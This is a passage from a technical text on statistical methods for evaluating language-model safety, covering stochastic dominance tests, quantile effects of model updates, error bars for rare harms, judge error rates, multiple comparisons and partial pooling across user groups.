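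t = (1/n) / √[(1/n)(1 − 1/n)/n] = √[n/(n − 1)].

With 1,000 prompts this t statistic is 1.0005, and with a million it is even closer to 1. The smallest t statistic can't be larger than this one, so it never reaches 1.64. The same happens at the harmless end of the scale, but it matters less there.

If k of Y's answers and none of X's lie above some level, t is about √k. The test therefore cannot detect a difference at harm levels that fewer than three of Y's answers exceed. Even three may be too few, because the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. If the models were equally safe, five answers above the level would all come from Y by chance about once in 32 tests, so an exact test would need five. Collecting more answers moves this limit further into the tail but never removes it, so the test always misses differences in the rarest, most severe failures.

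Coarse scales are an exception. Suppose the top category on a severity scale is "complete, usable instructions for serious harm", and 20 of Y's 1,000 answers fall into it but only 5 of X's. Then t is about 3 at that level, and the tester can establish dominance over the whole scale if the other levels also pass. But the scale treats all answers in the top category as equally bad.

Davidson and Duclos recommend claiming only restricted dominance, which covers a stated range. They give two ways to choose the range, and the first is an ethical judgment. In research on poverty, an analyst can argue that everyone below a survival line is equally deprived, so only the number of people below it matters. A safety tester could likewise decide that all answers above some level of harm are equally unacceptable and count them. This judgment is more convincing for working weapon instructions than for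 harms that can affect either one person or thousands.

The second way is to use the data to find the widest range over which the tester can reject non-dominance. The upper end of that range works like the limit of a confidence interval and normally rises as the sample grows. The tester could then report that X is safer at every severity level up to 7.5, and that there were too few answers to compare the models above that level. A follow-up, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, extends the method to second-order dominance and paired samples, and confirms that it still cannot establish dominance in the tails.

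### Almost stochastic dominance

Strict dominance fails if the curves cross even slightly. Leshno and Levy proposed a relaxed version in 2002, which tolerates a violation that is small relative to the total difference between the curves. Del Barrio and colleagues later defined the violation ratio with squared gaps between quantiles. For the claim that X is safer than Y, it is

ε = ∫ [max(Q_X(u) − Q_Y(u), 0)]² du / ∫ [Q_X(u) − Q_Y(u)]² du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

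A ratio ε of 0 means that X dominates Y, and a ratio of 1 means that Y dominates X. X "almost" dominates Y if ε is below a threshold that the tester chooses, which must be less than one half.

Squaring the gaps changes the result substantially. The gap goes against the claim that A is safer than B on 98% of the prompts, but by only 0.019, while it favours A by 0.931 on the other 2%. With squared gaps, ε is 0.02, so A almost dominates B. Leshno and Levy's original version does not square the gaps. The areas for and against A are then equal, as they always are when the means are equal, so ε is exactly one half.

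Almost dominance can also forgive the failures that matter most. Suppose X scores 1 on 99.9% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and Y scores 3 on every prompt. The ratio for X is

(0.001 × 7²) / (0.001 × 7² + 0.999 × 2²) = 0.012,

so X almost dominates Y, although one in a thousand of its answers is catastrophic and none of Y's is. The second-order version that Nitsure and colleagues use is even more lenient. It compares CVaR multiplied by the size of the tail, which makes differences in very small tails almost vanish, and the ratio in this example is less than one in ten million. A relaxed test therefore needs a separate check of the worst answers.

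### The first full application to language models

Other researchers had already used almost first-order dominance to compare language-processing systems. Nitsure and colleagues added second-order tests and applied both to large language models because they wanted a ranking that would penalize a model for its worst answers.

They first combined several metrics into one score per answer, which they call a metrics portfolio. Higher scores are better. To compute the score, they replaced each metric's value with its percentile among all the models' answers, then took a weighted geometric mean. A single bad result lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. With eight equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 90th percentile on seven and the 1st on the eighth gets 0.51, compared with 0.79 using an ordinary average.

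Percentiles make the result independent of each metric's scale, but they discard information about how severe each answer is. The worst answer in the pool is only one rank below the next worst, even if it is far more harmful. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

To rank many models without choosing a threshold for ε, the team averaged each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranked the models by this average, an approach they call relative dominance. They tested the difference between each pair with 1,000 bootstrap samples and corrected for the number of comparisons. Their algorithm appears to resample each model's scores separately, although all the models answered the same prompts. The paper gives a corrected variance formula for models that answer the same prompts. Running all the tests on 12 models took only about 18 seconds.

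The first data set, Mix-Instruct, has 5,000 test items with answers from 12 models. Eight automatic metrics compare each answer with a reference answer, so the risk in question is failing to follow instructions. ChatGPT also judged the answers in pairs, as a substitute for human judges. The team compared its rankings with mean win rate, which leaderboards use to record how often a model beats the others. These are the ranks of seven of the models:

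| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, ChatGPT's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Moss 6B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Flan-T5 drops from sixth place in the win-rate ranking to last in the second-order stochastic dominance ranking. It won a fair number of comparisons, but its bad answers were very bad, and a win rate doesn't measure how much a model wins or loses by. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 models, the win-rate ranking orders 16 differently from the ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments, while the second-order ranking orders 9 differently.

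The first-order ranking also disagrees on 9 pairs and already places Flan-T5 eleventh. Most of the improvement therefore comes from measuring margins, and little from the extra attention to the tail. No published ranking for this data set uses the plain mean of the portfolio, so it's unclear whether the mean would also have revealed Flan-T5's weakness.

The second data set is more relevant to safety. The team took about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and collected ten completions of each from five models. An automated service scored the completions on six kinds of toxicity. First-order and second-order rankings were nearly identical on this data set.

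Other choices had more influence. On the toxic openings, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the service scored only the completion, and first when it scored the opening and completion together. When they were scored together, Falcon 40B came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic openings, but second on the two sets combined. Relative dominance can produce this reversal because violation ratios don't average across data sets and the percentiles change with the pool. A ranking by mean toxicity could not, because every model completed the same openings. A reversal this large is still surprising, and the combined ranking deserves little weight.

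### Several kinds of harm at once

Combining metrics into a portfolio, or testing each metric separately, can miss how often harms occur together. Suppose two models each give toxic answers to 10% of prompts and false answers to 10%. One model's toxic answers are all false too, while the other's are all true. Separate tests for toxicity and falsehood would find no difference between the models.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends first-order dominance to several metrics. Model X dominates model Y if their answers can be paired so that X's answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The paper finds the best pairing with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty. The penalty here counts only the metrics on which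 X is worse.

With n samples and d metrics, the error of plain optimal transport shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so a tester with nine metrics would need 512 times as much data to halve it. Rioux and colleagues add a smoothing term that removes most of this problem and speeds up the calculation. On Mix-Instruct, their ranking of the 12 models was the closest to the one based on ChatGPT's scores, with the portfolio a little behind. But the cost function in this experiment is also smoothed and is above zero even when X is better on every metric, so the resulting ratio can rank models but can't certify that one dominates another.

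### Dominance constraints in safety training

Developers can also use dominance while they train a model. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes a method that trains a model so that the rewards for answers people preferred dominate those for answers they rejected. According to the 2025 survey *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, the method works whether or not the preferred and rejected answers come in pairs.

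Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, applied dominance to harm. They started from Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method with two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, or "cost". It makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. They require

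∫ max(Q_before(u) − Q_after(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

with κ set to 10 points on the cost scale.

This condition adds up the improvements and leaves out the quantiles that get worse, so it doesn't guarantee dominance, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a 10-point reduction is required, and training lowers the cost by 11 points at 95% of the quantiles but raises it by 100 points at the worst 5%. The improvements add up to 10.45 points, so the model passes. Its average cost has fallen by only 5.45 points, so it would fail a Safe RLHF limit that required the same reduction. With equal weights, the new condition is therefore weaker than the one it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues report that the worsening typically disappears as training proceeds, but the condition doesn't require this.

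The researchers also tried versions that put more weight on the high quantiles, which makes the loophole much smaller. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each version. The harm model used in training classified the trained models' answers to a standard set of test prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o mini compared their answers to HarmBench prompts with those of a Safe RLHF model. Some of the HarmBench comparisons were ties.

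| Weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Near one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The version with equal weights, which is closest to plain first-order dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF. The gains came from weighting the tail, and several were small compared with the variation between training runs. Power weighting had the clearest lead on HarmBench. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so neither model dominates the other at either order. The CVaR version's answers also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

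### Comparing user groups

The same tests can compare how one model treats two groups of users, with the groups in place of X and Y. If the tester sent each request in two versions, one for each group (for example, in two languages), the bootstrap should keep each pair together. If the groups sent different prompts, the tester should first give both groups the same mix of topics, as with refusal rates, and then resample each group separately.

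Dominance can show a difference that a pass rate hides. In the earlier example, two groups had equal pass rates at a cut-off of 5. The first group's severity scores were 0, 1 and 5, and the second group's were 4 and 10. In sorted order, each of the first group's scores is lower than the second group's score in the same position, so the first group dominates at first order, which means its pass rate is at least as high as the second group's at every cut-off.

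In model B, all 20 bad prompts are among the smaller group's 100, so the distribution of results for everyone else first-order dominates the smaller group's. Because B has only two levels of failure probability, the tester can also reject non-dominance. The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 4, for a t statistic of 5. B has the same average as A, but anyone who prefers less harm must accept that B serves its smaller group worse than everyone else.

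### When the curves cross

If neither model dominates at first order, a report should state where the curves cross and how many prompts lie on each side. For A and B, it would show that B is safer on 98% of prompts and A on the other 2%. It can also give the second-order result and the range of harm levels over which the data establish restricted dominance.

When the second-order curves cross too, the choice depends on how much worse severe harm is than mild harm, and the report can give the point at which the preference changes. In the earlier example, one model scores 1 on 99.9% of prompts and 10 on the rest, while the other scores 3 on every prompt. If an answer that scores 3 is three times as bad as one that scores 1, the first model is better unless an answer that scores 10 is more than about 2,000 times as bad as one that scores 1. Few people would set that ratio so high for rude replies,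 but most would set it much higher for instructions that could kill many people, and would therefore choose the second model.

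## Quantile effects: where in the distribution a change helps or hurts

A quantile effect is the difference between two distributions at a given quantile. Quantile effects are most useful for judging a model update, because they show which parts of the distribution improved and which got worse.

Let Q_old(u) and Q_new(u) be the harm quantiles before and after the update. The quantile effect at level u is

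Δ(u) = Q_new(u) − Q_old(u),

so a negative value means less harm. On a plot of the two distribution functions, it is the horizontal distance between the curves at height u. If it is zero or negative at every level, the new version dominates the old one at first order.

The mean of a distribution is the average of all its quantiles, so the average quantile effect equals the difference in means. Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B. The quantile effect is 0.001 − 0.02 = −0.019 below the 98th percentile and 0.951 − 0.02 = +0.931 above it. Because the two models have the same mean, the average is zero:

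0.98 × (−0.019) + 0.02 × 0.931 = −0.0186 + 0.0186 = 0.

### From a single number to a curve

If a treatment adds the same amount to every score, one number describes its effect. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, showed that a function can replace that number when the amount varies:

Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x.

Here F and G are the distribution functions before and after the treatment. For an old score x, the formula computes the share of old scores at or below x, then subtracts x from the new score at that same share. Lehmann described the same idea in a 1975 textbook with D'Abrera.

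Doksum assumed continuous distributions, in which many cases don't share the same score. Model A breaks that assumption because all its prompts score 0.02. The formula then gives a single effect, +0.931, and leaves out the improvement on the other 98% of prompts. Defining the effect by the quantile level u instead of the score x avoids this.

In 1978, Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression, which estimates how a quantile depends on other variables. Ordinary regression estimates a mean by finding the line with the smallest total squared error. Quantile regression estimates the 95th percentile by finding the line with the smallest total weighted error, weighting each unit by which the line is too low by 0.95 and each unit by which it is too high by 0.05. If the model version is the only explanatory variable, its coefficient is the quantile effect.

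Adding other variables to the regression changes what it compares. At the 95th percentile of all prompts, B looks better than A by 0.019. If the regression also includes the user group and lets the effect differ between groups, it compares the 95th percentiles within each group. B is still better by 0.019 for most users, but it is worse by 0.931 for the smaller group, because a fifth of that group's prompts are bad.

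### A welfare reform that changed average income by $14

A welfare experiment in Connecticut provides the best-known evidence that quantile effects can reveal what a mean hides. Between January 1996 and February 1997, the research organization MDRC randomly assigned 2,396 cases to a new programme, Jobs First, and 2,407 to the existing one. Jobs First let people earn up to the poverty line without losing benefits, but stopped benefits after 21 months unless they got an exemption or extension. The old programme had no time limit but cut benefits as earnings rose.

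Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, compared the two groups' incomes from earnings, cash welfare and food stamps. In the first seven quarters, before the time limit affected anyone, Jobs First raised average income by $294 a quarter. In the next nine quarters, the average gain was only $14, on a base of $2,733. These are the quarterly incomes in that later period (here, higher is better):

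| Percentile | Old programme | Jobs First | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20th | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 30th | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| 40th | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 50th | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 60th | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
| 70th | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 80th | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 90th | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |

The $14 average reflects both losses in the lower part of the distribution and gains in the upper half. Someone who looked only at the mean would have concluded that the reform barely changed income.

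Comparing averages for subgroups would not have revealed this either. The average effects were almost the same for women who had finished high school and women who hadn't, but the quantile effects varied as much within each group as in the whole sample. In a follow-up, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated earnings as if the reform had the same effect on everyone in a subgroup, and the results matched the observed quantile effects poorly.

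### First uses with language models

Few published evaluations of language models report quantile effects, so using them in safety tests mostly means borrowing methods from economics. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying these methods to language models, but it compares distribution functions instead of quantiles.

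Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, report harm quantiles before and after training, so readers can calculate the change at those quantiles. They gave three open-weight models 700 harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. After Qwen-3.5-4B was trained on safe answers, the share of answers with a harm probability above 0.4 fell from 43.0% to 35.0%, but the 90th percentile of harm probability rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The rise is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

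They also tested a method for preserving a model's safety while a developer trains it for a new task. They trained Qwen-3.5-9B on three tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. The share of harmful answers stayed within about one percentage point of its starting value, 54.6%, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857, depending on the task. These figures average only three training runs per task, and the runs varied considerably, but the pattern was the same for all three tasks.

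### Why a quantile effect may not describe any one prompt

A quantile effect describes the effect on individuals only if everyone keeps the same rank, an assumption called rank invariance. The 30th percentile of income was $300 lower under Jobs First, but a woman who would have been at the 30th percentile under the old programme didn't necessarily lose $300, because Jobs First may have changed how the women ranked by income.

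The same is true of prompts. Here are invented severity scores for two versions of a model:

| Prompt about | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Phishing emails | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Picking locks | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Online bullying | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Explosives | 0 | 9 | +9 |

Both versions have the scores 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9, so every quantile effect is zero. The mean and CVaR are also the same, and a dominance test would show no difference. Yet the new version gives a very harmful answer to a question about explosives that the old version handled safely.

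This could also happen on a larger scale. If an update to model B fixed its 20 bad prompts and broke 20 others, every quantile effect would be zero, even though the harm might have moved to a different group of users.

Quantile effects do allow one conclusion about individuals. If no prompt had got worse, no harm quantile could have risen, so a positive effect at any quantile proves that at least one prompt got worse. Bitler and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that Jobs First reduced some women's incomes. However, prompts can get worse without any quantile rising, as the table shows.

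### Running both versions on the same prompts

Economists usually need assumptions such as rank invariance because they can't observe the same person with and without a treatment. Each woman in Connecticut was in one programme, and nobody knows what she would have earned in the other. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model don't have this problem, since they can question the same simulated person under any condition. A safety tester can likewise send the same prompts to both versions and calculate the change on each.

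Some of those changes will be due to chance. If a tester ran model A twice, with one answer per prompt each time, about 20 of the 1,000 prompts would go from pass to fail and another 20 from fail to pass. Sampling several answers to each prompt helps separate real changes from chance.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares older and newer models question by question, using a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved, got worse or stayed the same. Two pairs of models answered the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but results got reliably worse on 254 questions while getting reliably better on 306. The median change on these questions was nine answers in ten, far too large to be chance. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 also had changes in both directions, but the paper gives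 inconsistent totals for the number of changed questions, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

The smaller changes are less trustworthy. Cacioli used one threshold for all questions in a pair, in practice a change of at least two answers in ten. A question that both versions had a 50% chance of getting right would cross that threshold by luck about half the time. Single answers are also unreliable. For the Llama pair, a test with one answer per question at temperature 0 flagged 329 changes. By Cacioli's method, 83 of those were not reliable, and the test missed 179 of the 425 changes that were.

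Other researchers count negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them in updates with smaller average gains, so a nearly constant score is poor evidence that little has changed. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They suggest sending high-risk questions back to the old model.

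The comparison these studies make for correct answers also works for safety. Weidener and colleagues used it to count changes between helping and refusing across successive versions of Claude Opus. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies it to a technique that saves memory by storing a model's record of the conversation less precisely. The researchers checked whether the model's response to each prompt changed from refusal to compliance, and used 450 harmless prompts to look for new over-refusals.

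### What to report about an update

A report on an update can state how many prompts got worse, by how much, and which ones they are. In the change from A to B, 980 prompts improved by 0.019 each and 20 got worse by 0.931 each, all from one group of users. A report that counted only changes larger than 0.1 would include the 20 losses but omit all the improvements, so it should also give the mean change, which is zero.

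The list of prompts that got worse needs a second check because the largest measured changes are partly due to chance, and the true changes are usually smaller. The tester can rerun the listed prompts on both versions and report the change in the new answers. This takes little work when the list is short.

Developers can also limit per-prompt losses during training. Entesari and Fazlyab's method aims to ensure that no more than 5% of safety examples get worse by more than a set amount, measured by how likely the model is to give the approved safe answer. A count like this is hard to control during training, so they replaced it with a smoother condition. With the settings in their main experiments, that condition limits the average loss across examples and counts improvements as zero, so gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. The basic condition that Chittepu and colleagues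 used instead adds up the improvements and ignores the losses.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

A tester who looks at many quantiles will find some apparent effects by chance. Bitler and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval at each of 97 percentiles. For income after the time limit, ten effects were significantly negative and 25 were significantly positive. If Jobs First had made no difference, we would still expect about five in each direction to look significant, and errors at neighbouring percentiles tend to occur together.

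The researchers therefore also tested ranges of percentiles. The p-value was 0.022 for the largest loss between the 19th and 38th percentiles, and 0.009 for the largest gain between the 48th and 88th. The researchers seem to have chosen these ranges after seeing the curve, which would make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

A simultaneous confidence band avoids this problem because it is designed to contain the whole true curve in, say, 95% of tests. One way to build it is to

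1. estimate the quantile effect at each level of interest
2. draw bootstrap samples of the prompts, as in a dominance test, and recalculate all the effects for each sample
3. divide each effect's deviation from the original estimate by its standard error, and record the largest result in each resample, ignoring signs
4. find the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, and use it in place of the usual 1.96 when calculating the intervals.

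The band is wider than separate intervals, but often only slightly. In simulations with a five-point scale, Hirata and colleagues found that their bands for distribution functions were 1.26 times as wide as separate intervals and contained the whole true curve 95.1% of the time.

Comparing several models requires a similar correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

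Bands don't make extreme quantiles easier to estimate. Bitler and colleagues left out the 98th and 99th percentiles because the estimates there were too variable. Model B's bad prompts all lie in that range.

### When scores take only a few values

Quantile effects are most informative when scores can take many values. With pass-or-fail labels, they add no information beyond the change in the failure rate, for the same reason that dominance tests add none.

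A scale with only a few grades causes a milder version of the same problem. Hirata and colleagues give the example of an update that cuts the share of answers with the lowest quality rating from 20% to 10%, while the median rating stays at 3, so the quantile effect at the median is zero. They recommend comparing the distribution functions at each cut-off instead, which in this example shows a fall of ten percentage points at the lowest rating.

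They tried this on two older models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, using 695 prompts, human ratings from 1 to 5 for 200 answers, and an AI judge's scores for all of them. These are the estimated changes from switching to Mixtral:

| Human rating | Change in share of answers (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 or lower | +1.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 or lower | −5.8 | 6.6 |
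| 4 or lower | −5.2 | 6.8 |

The estimates could mean that Mixtral gave more very poor answers but fewer mediocre ones. But each estimate is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain the pattern. The team also imitated a randomized experiment by using only one model's answer to each prompt, although both were available, so the analysis can't show on which prompts the results changed.

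Harm scores are often clustered at zero, as earnings were in Connecticut. Before the time limit took effect, about half of all quarterly earnings there were zero, so the effects were zero at almost every quantile below the median. Similarly, if a model refuses most harmful requests, only the top of its harm score distribution will show any change.

As in SHARP, a lower harm score may only mean that a model refused more often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared eight model releases, gives a similar warning. Leaving out refusals doesn't solve this, because two versions may refuse different prompts, and the tester would be comparing answers to different sets of prompts. With paired results, the tester can count how many prompts went from a refusal to a harmful answer, from a harmful answer to a refusal, or from one level of harm to another.

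## How much evidence a claim about the tail needs

Every measure of the tail relies on a few bad cases. The worst 1% of a 1,000-prompt test is ten prompts, and a breakdown by language or user group leaves even fewer in each part. Measuring the tail as well as the mean therefore requires more prompts and a more accurate judge.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives no unacceptable answers to n independent prompts from one group. If its true failure rate for that group is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

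(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean prompts, the group's failure rate could still be 3%, which is higher than model A's. A single failure in n prompts raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex ones with long conversations. If no failures appear, these samples rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 0.3% for the simple tests and 3% for the complex ones. That is reasonable for an overall rate, but if the 100 conversations are split equally among ten groups, a group with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%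 (the 3/n approximation behind the earlier figures is too rough for ten cases).

Comparisons between groups take more data. Suppose a model fails one group 1% of the time and another 2% of the time. A tester needs about 2,300 prompts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The tester would need about 300,000 prompts without a single grave failure to show that such failures happen on fewer than one prompt in 100,000. Importance sampling and tail forecasts can reduce the number of prompts needed, but only by adding assumptions.

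### Prompts that share a template

The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent. Prompts from one template usually aren't, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians call such a set a cluster. If each template supplies m prompts, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

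With 1,000 prompts from 50 templates and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the test gives about as much information as 95 independent prompts. A tester who treated all 1,000 prompts as independent would report error bars less than a third as wide as they should be. The tester can instead average the results within each template and calculate the error from the 50 averages, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

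A clean test gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is then to count templates rather than prompts, and 50 clean templates are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Counting templates is probably too strict for most tests, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases of a request can have very different failure probabilities. The right count is somewhere between the number of templates and the number of prompts.

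Shared templates matter less in comparisons between groups like Khorramrouz and Levy's, where differences between templates affect all groups alike and largely cancel.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that separate safety benchmarks also duplicate one another, so a good score on a second benchmark may add much less evidence than you would expect from its number of prompts.

### Judge errors when harm is rare

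Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 answers, the expected results are

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the judge's flags are correct, and it reports a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. If 10% of the answers were harmful, 91% of the same judge's flags would be correct. So a judge that works well on a model that often gives harmful answers can be nearly useless for measuring one that rarely does.

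A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%.

But this correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. If the tester assumed a rate of 0.9%, the estimate would double to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would be negative.

Error rates like these occur in practice. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each of its own conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful by the classifier's standard, only about 7% of Claude's flags would be right. Anthropic can accept this because it uses the flags to find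 cases to check, and the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But an estimate of how common misuse is based on the raw flags would be far too high.

To measure a rare harm, experts can relabel every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 1,094 answers and find the 95 harmful ones. Estimating how many harmful answers the judge missed is harder, and requires reading a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no harmful answers, but by the rule of three the judge could still have missed almost 300, three times as many as it caught. If the sample did contain one, the estimate would be 99 missed answers, although the true number is 5.

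The experts can use their time better by reading many of the answers that the judge scored just below its cut-off and only a few of the plain refusals. Each harmful answer they find then counts for the number of answers it represents. If they read one in two borderline answers and one in 200 refusals, a harmful answer counts as 2 in the first set and 200 in the second.

Anthropic also asks testers to compare the judge's labels with those of human experts. Overall agreement is a poor measure for rare harms, since a judge that never flags anything would agree with the experts on 99.9% of the answers in this example. The tester should report agreement separately for harmful and safe answers, and for each group. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in Hindi and 3% in Odia, a model that is equally safe in both languages will appear two percentage points less safe in Odia.

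### Six false alarms in 112 cells

Claude Fable 5.1's system card covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, so a full breakdown would have 112 cells. If the model behaved the same in every cell, and a tester checked each one for a difference at the 5% significance level, about six would look significant by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real problems harder to find. Suppose the overall failure rate is 5%, and a tester runs 100 prompts in each cell to find cells that do worse. One cell has a true failure rate of 10%.

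| Cells the tester checks | Failures needed in a cell | Chance of catching the bad cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 12 | 30% |
| 112 | 15 | 7% |

With 1,000 prompts per cell, the tester would detect the bad cell more than 99% of the time, even after correcting for 112 comparisons, but the test would need 112,000 prompts.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, usually to 5%. The tester sorts the 112 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than k × 0.05/112, and flags the first k cells. This is about as demanding as Bonferroni if only one cell is bad, but if ten are bad, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is ten times as high. The procedure suits a developer who wants a list of problems to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

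The middle row of the table shows the benefit of choosing a few groups before the test, for example from past complaints. Zhou set rules in advance for comparing tail shapes for the same reason. A tester can still look through the other cells for surprises, but should retest any on new prompts before calling them real. If the tester retested all six false alarms at the 5% level, usually none would reappear.

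### Partial pooling

A cell with 20 prompts gives a very rough failure rate, while the overall rate may say little about that cell. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × cell's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = n/(n + k).

The constant k is larger when the differences between cells are closer to what chance alone would produce. Suppose the overall rate is 5% and k is 100. A cell with 4 failures in 20 prompts has a raw rate of 20% but an estimate of 7.5%. A cell with 100 failures in 500 prompts has the same raw rate but an estimate of 17.5%.

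More elaborate versions estimate an effect for each policy area and each language, then let the estimate for a particular combination depart from the sum of the two effects if the data are strong enough. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to ten languages. They measured its predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.940, and still 0.875 for a language left out of the fitting, for which simple rates could not predict results.

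Pooling assumes that groups resemble one another, so it can hide a weakness confined to one group. Model B's smaller group has a failure rate of 19.1% on 100 prompts, while the overall rate is 2%. With k = 100, pooling would estimate that group's rate at 10.6%, little more than half the true figure. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

### A test that adapts to group size

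*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a test that takes each group's size into account. The test compares a group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

Their procedure starts with four counts: favourable and unfavourable decisions, inside and outside the group. If every count is at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the difference in rates by its standard error and rejects equality if the result is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. If any count is lower, it uses a Bayesian method. This method starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before anyone sees the data. The default prior treats all combinations of probabilities for the four categories as equally likely. The method updates the prior with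 the counts, draws many plausible pairs of rates, and reports a violation if the range containing the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

The team tried this on two standard data sets, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and Adult (census data on income). They trained a classifier on 20 random splits of each and compared their test with a fixed limit of ten percentage points. In some small groups, the gap exceeded the fixed limit but could be explained by chance under the test. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, while the test never found a violation. In a large group in Adult, the test detected a gap that was below the limit.

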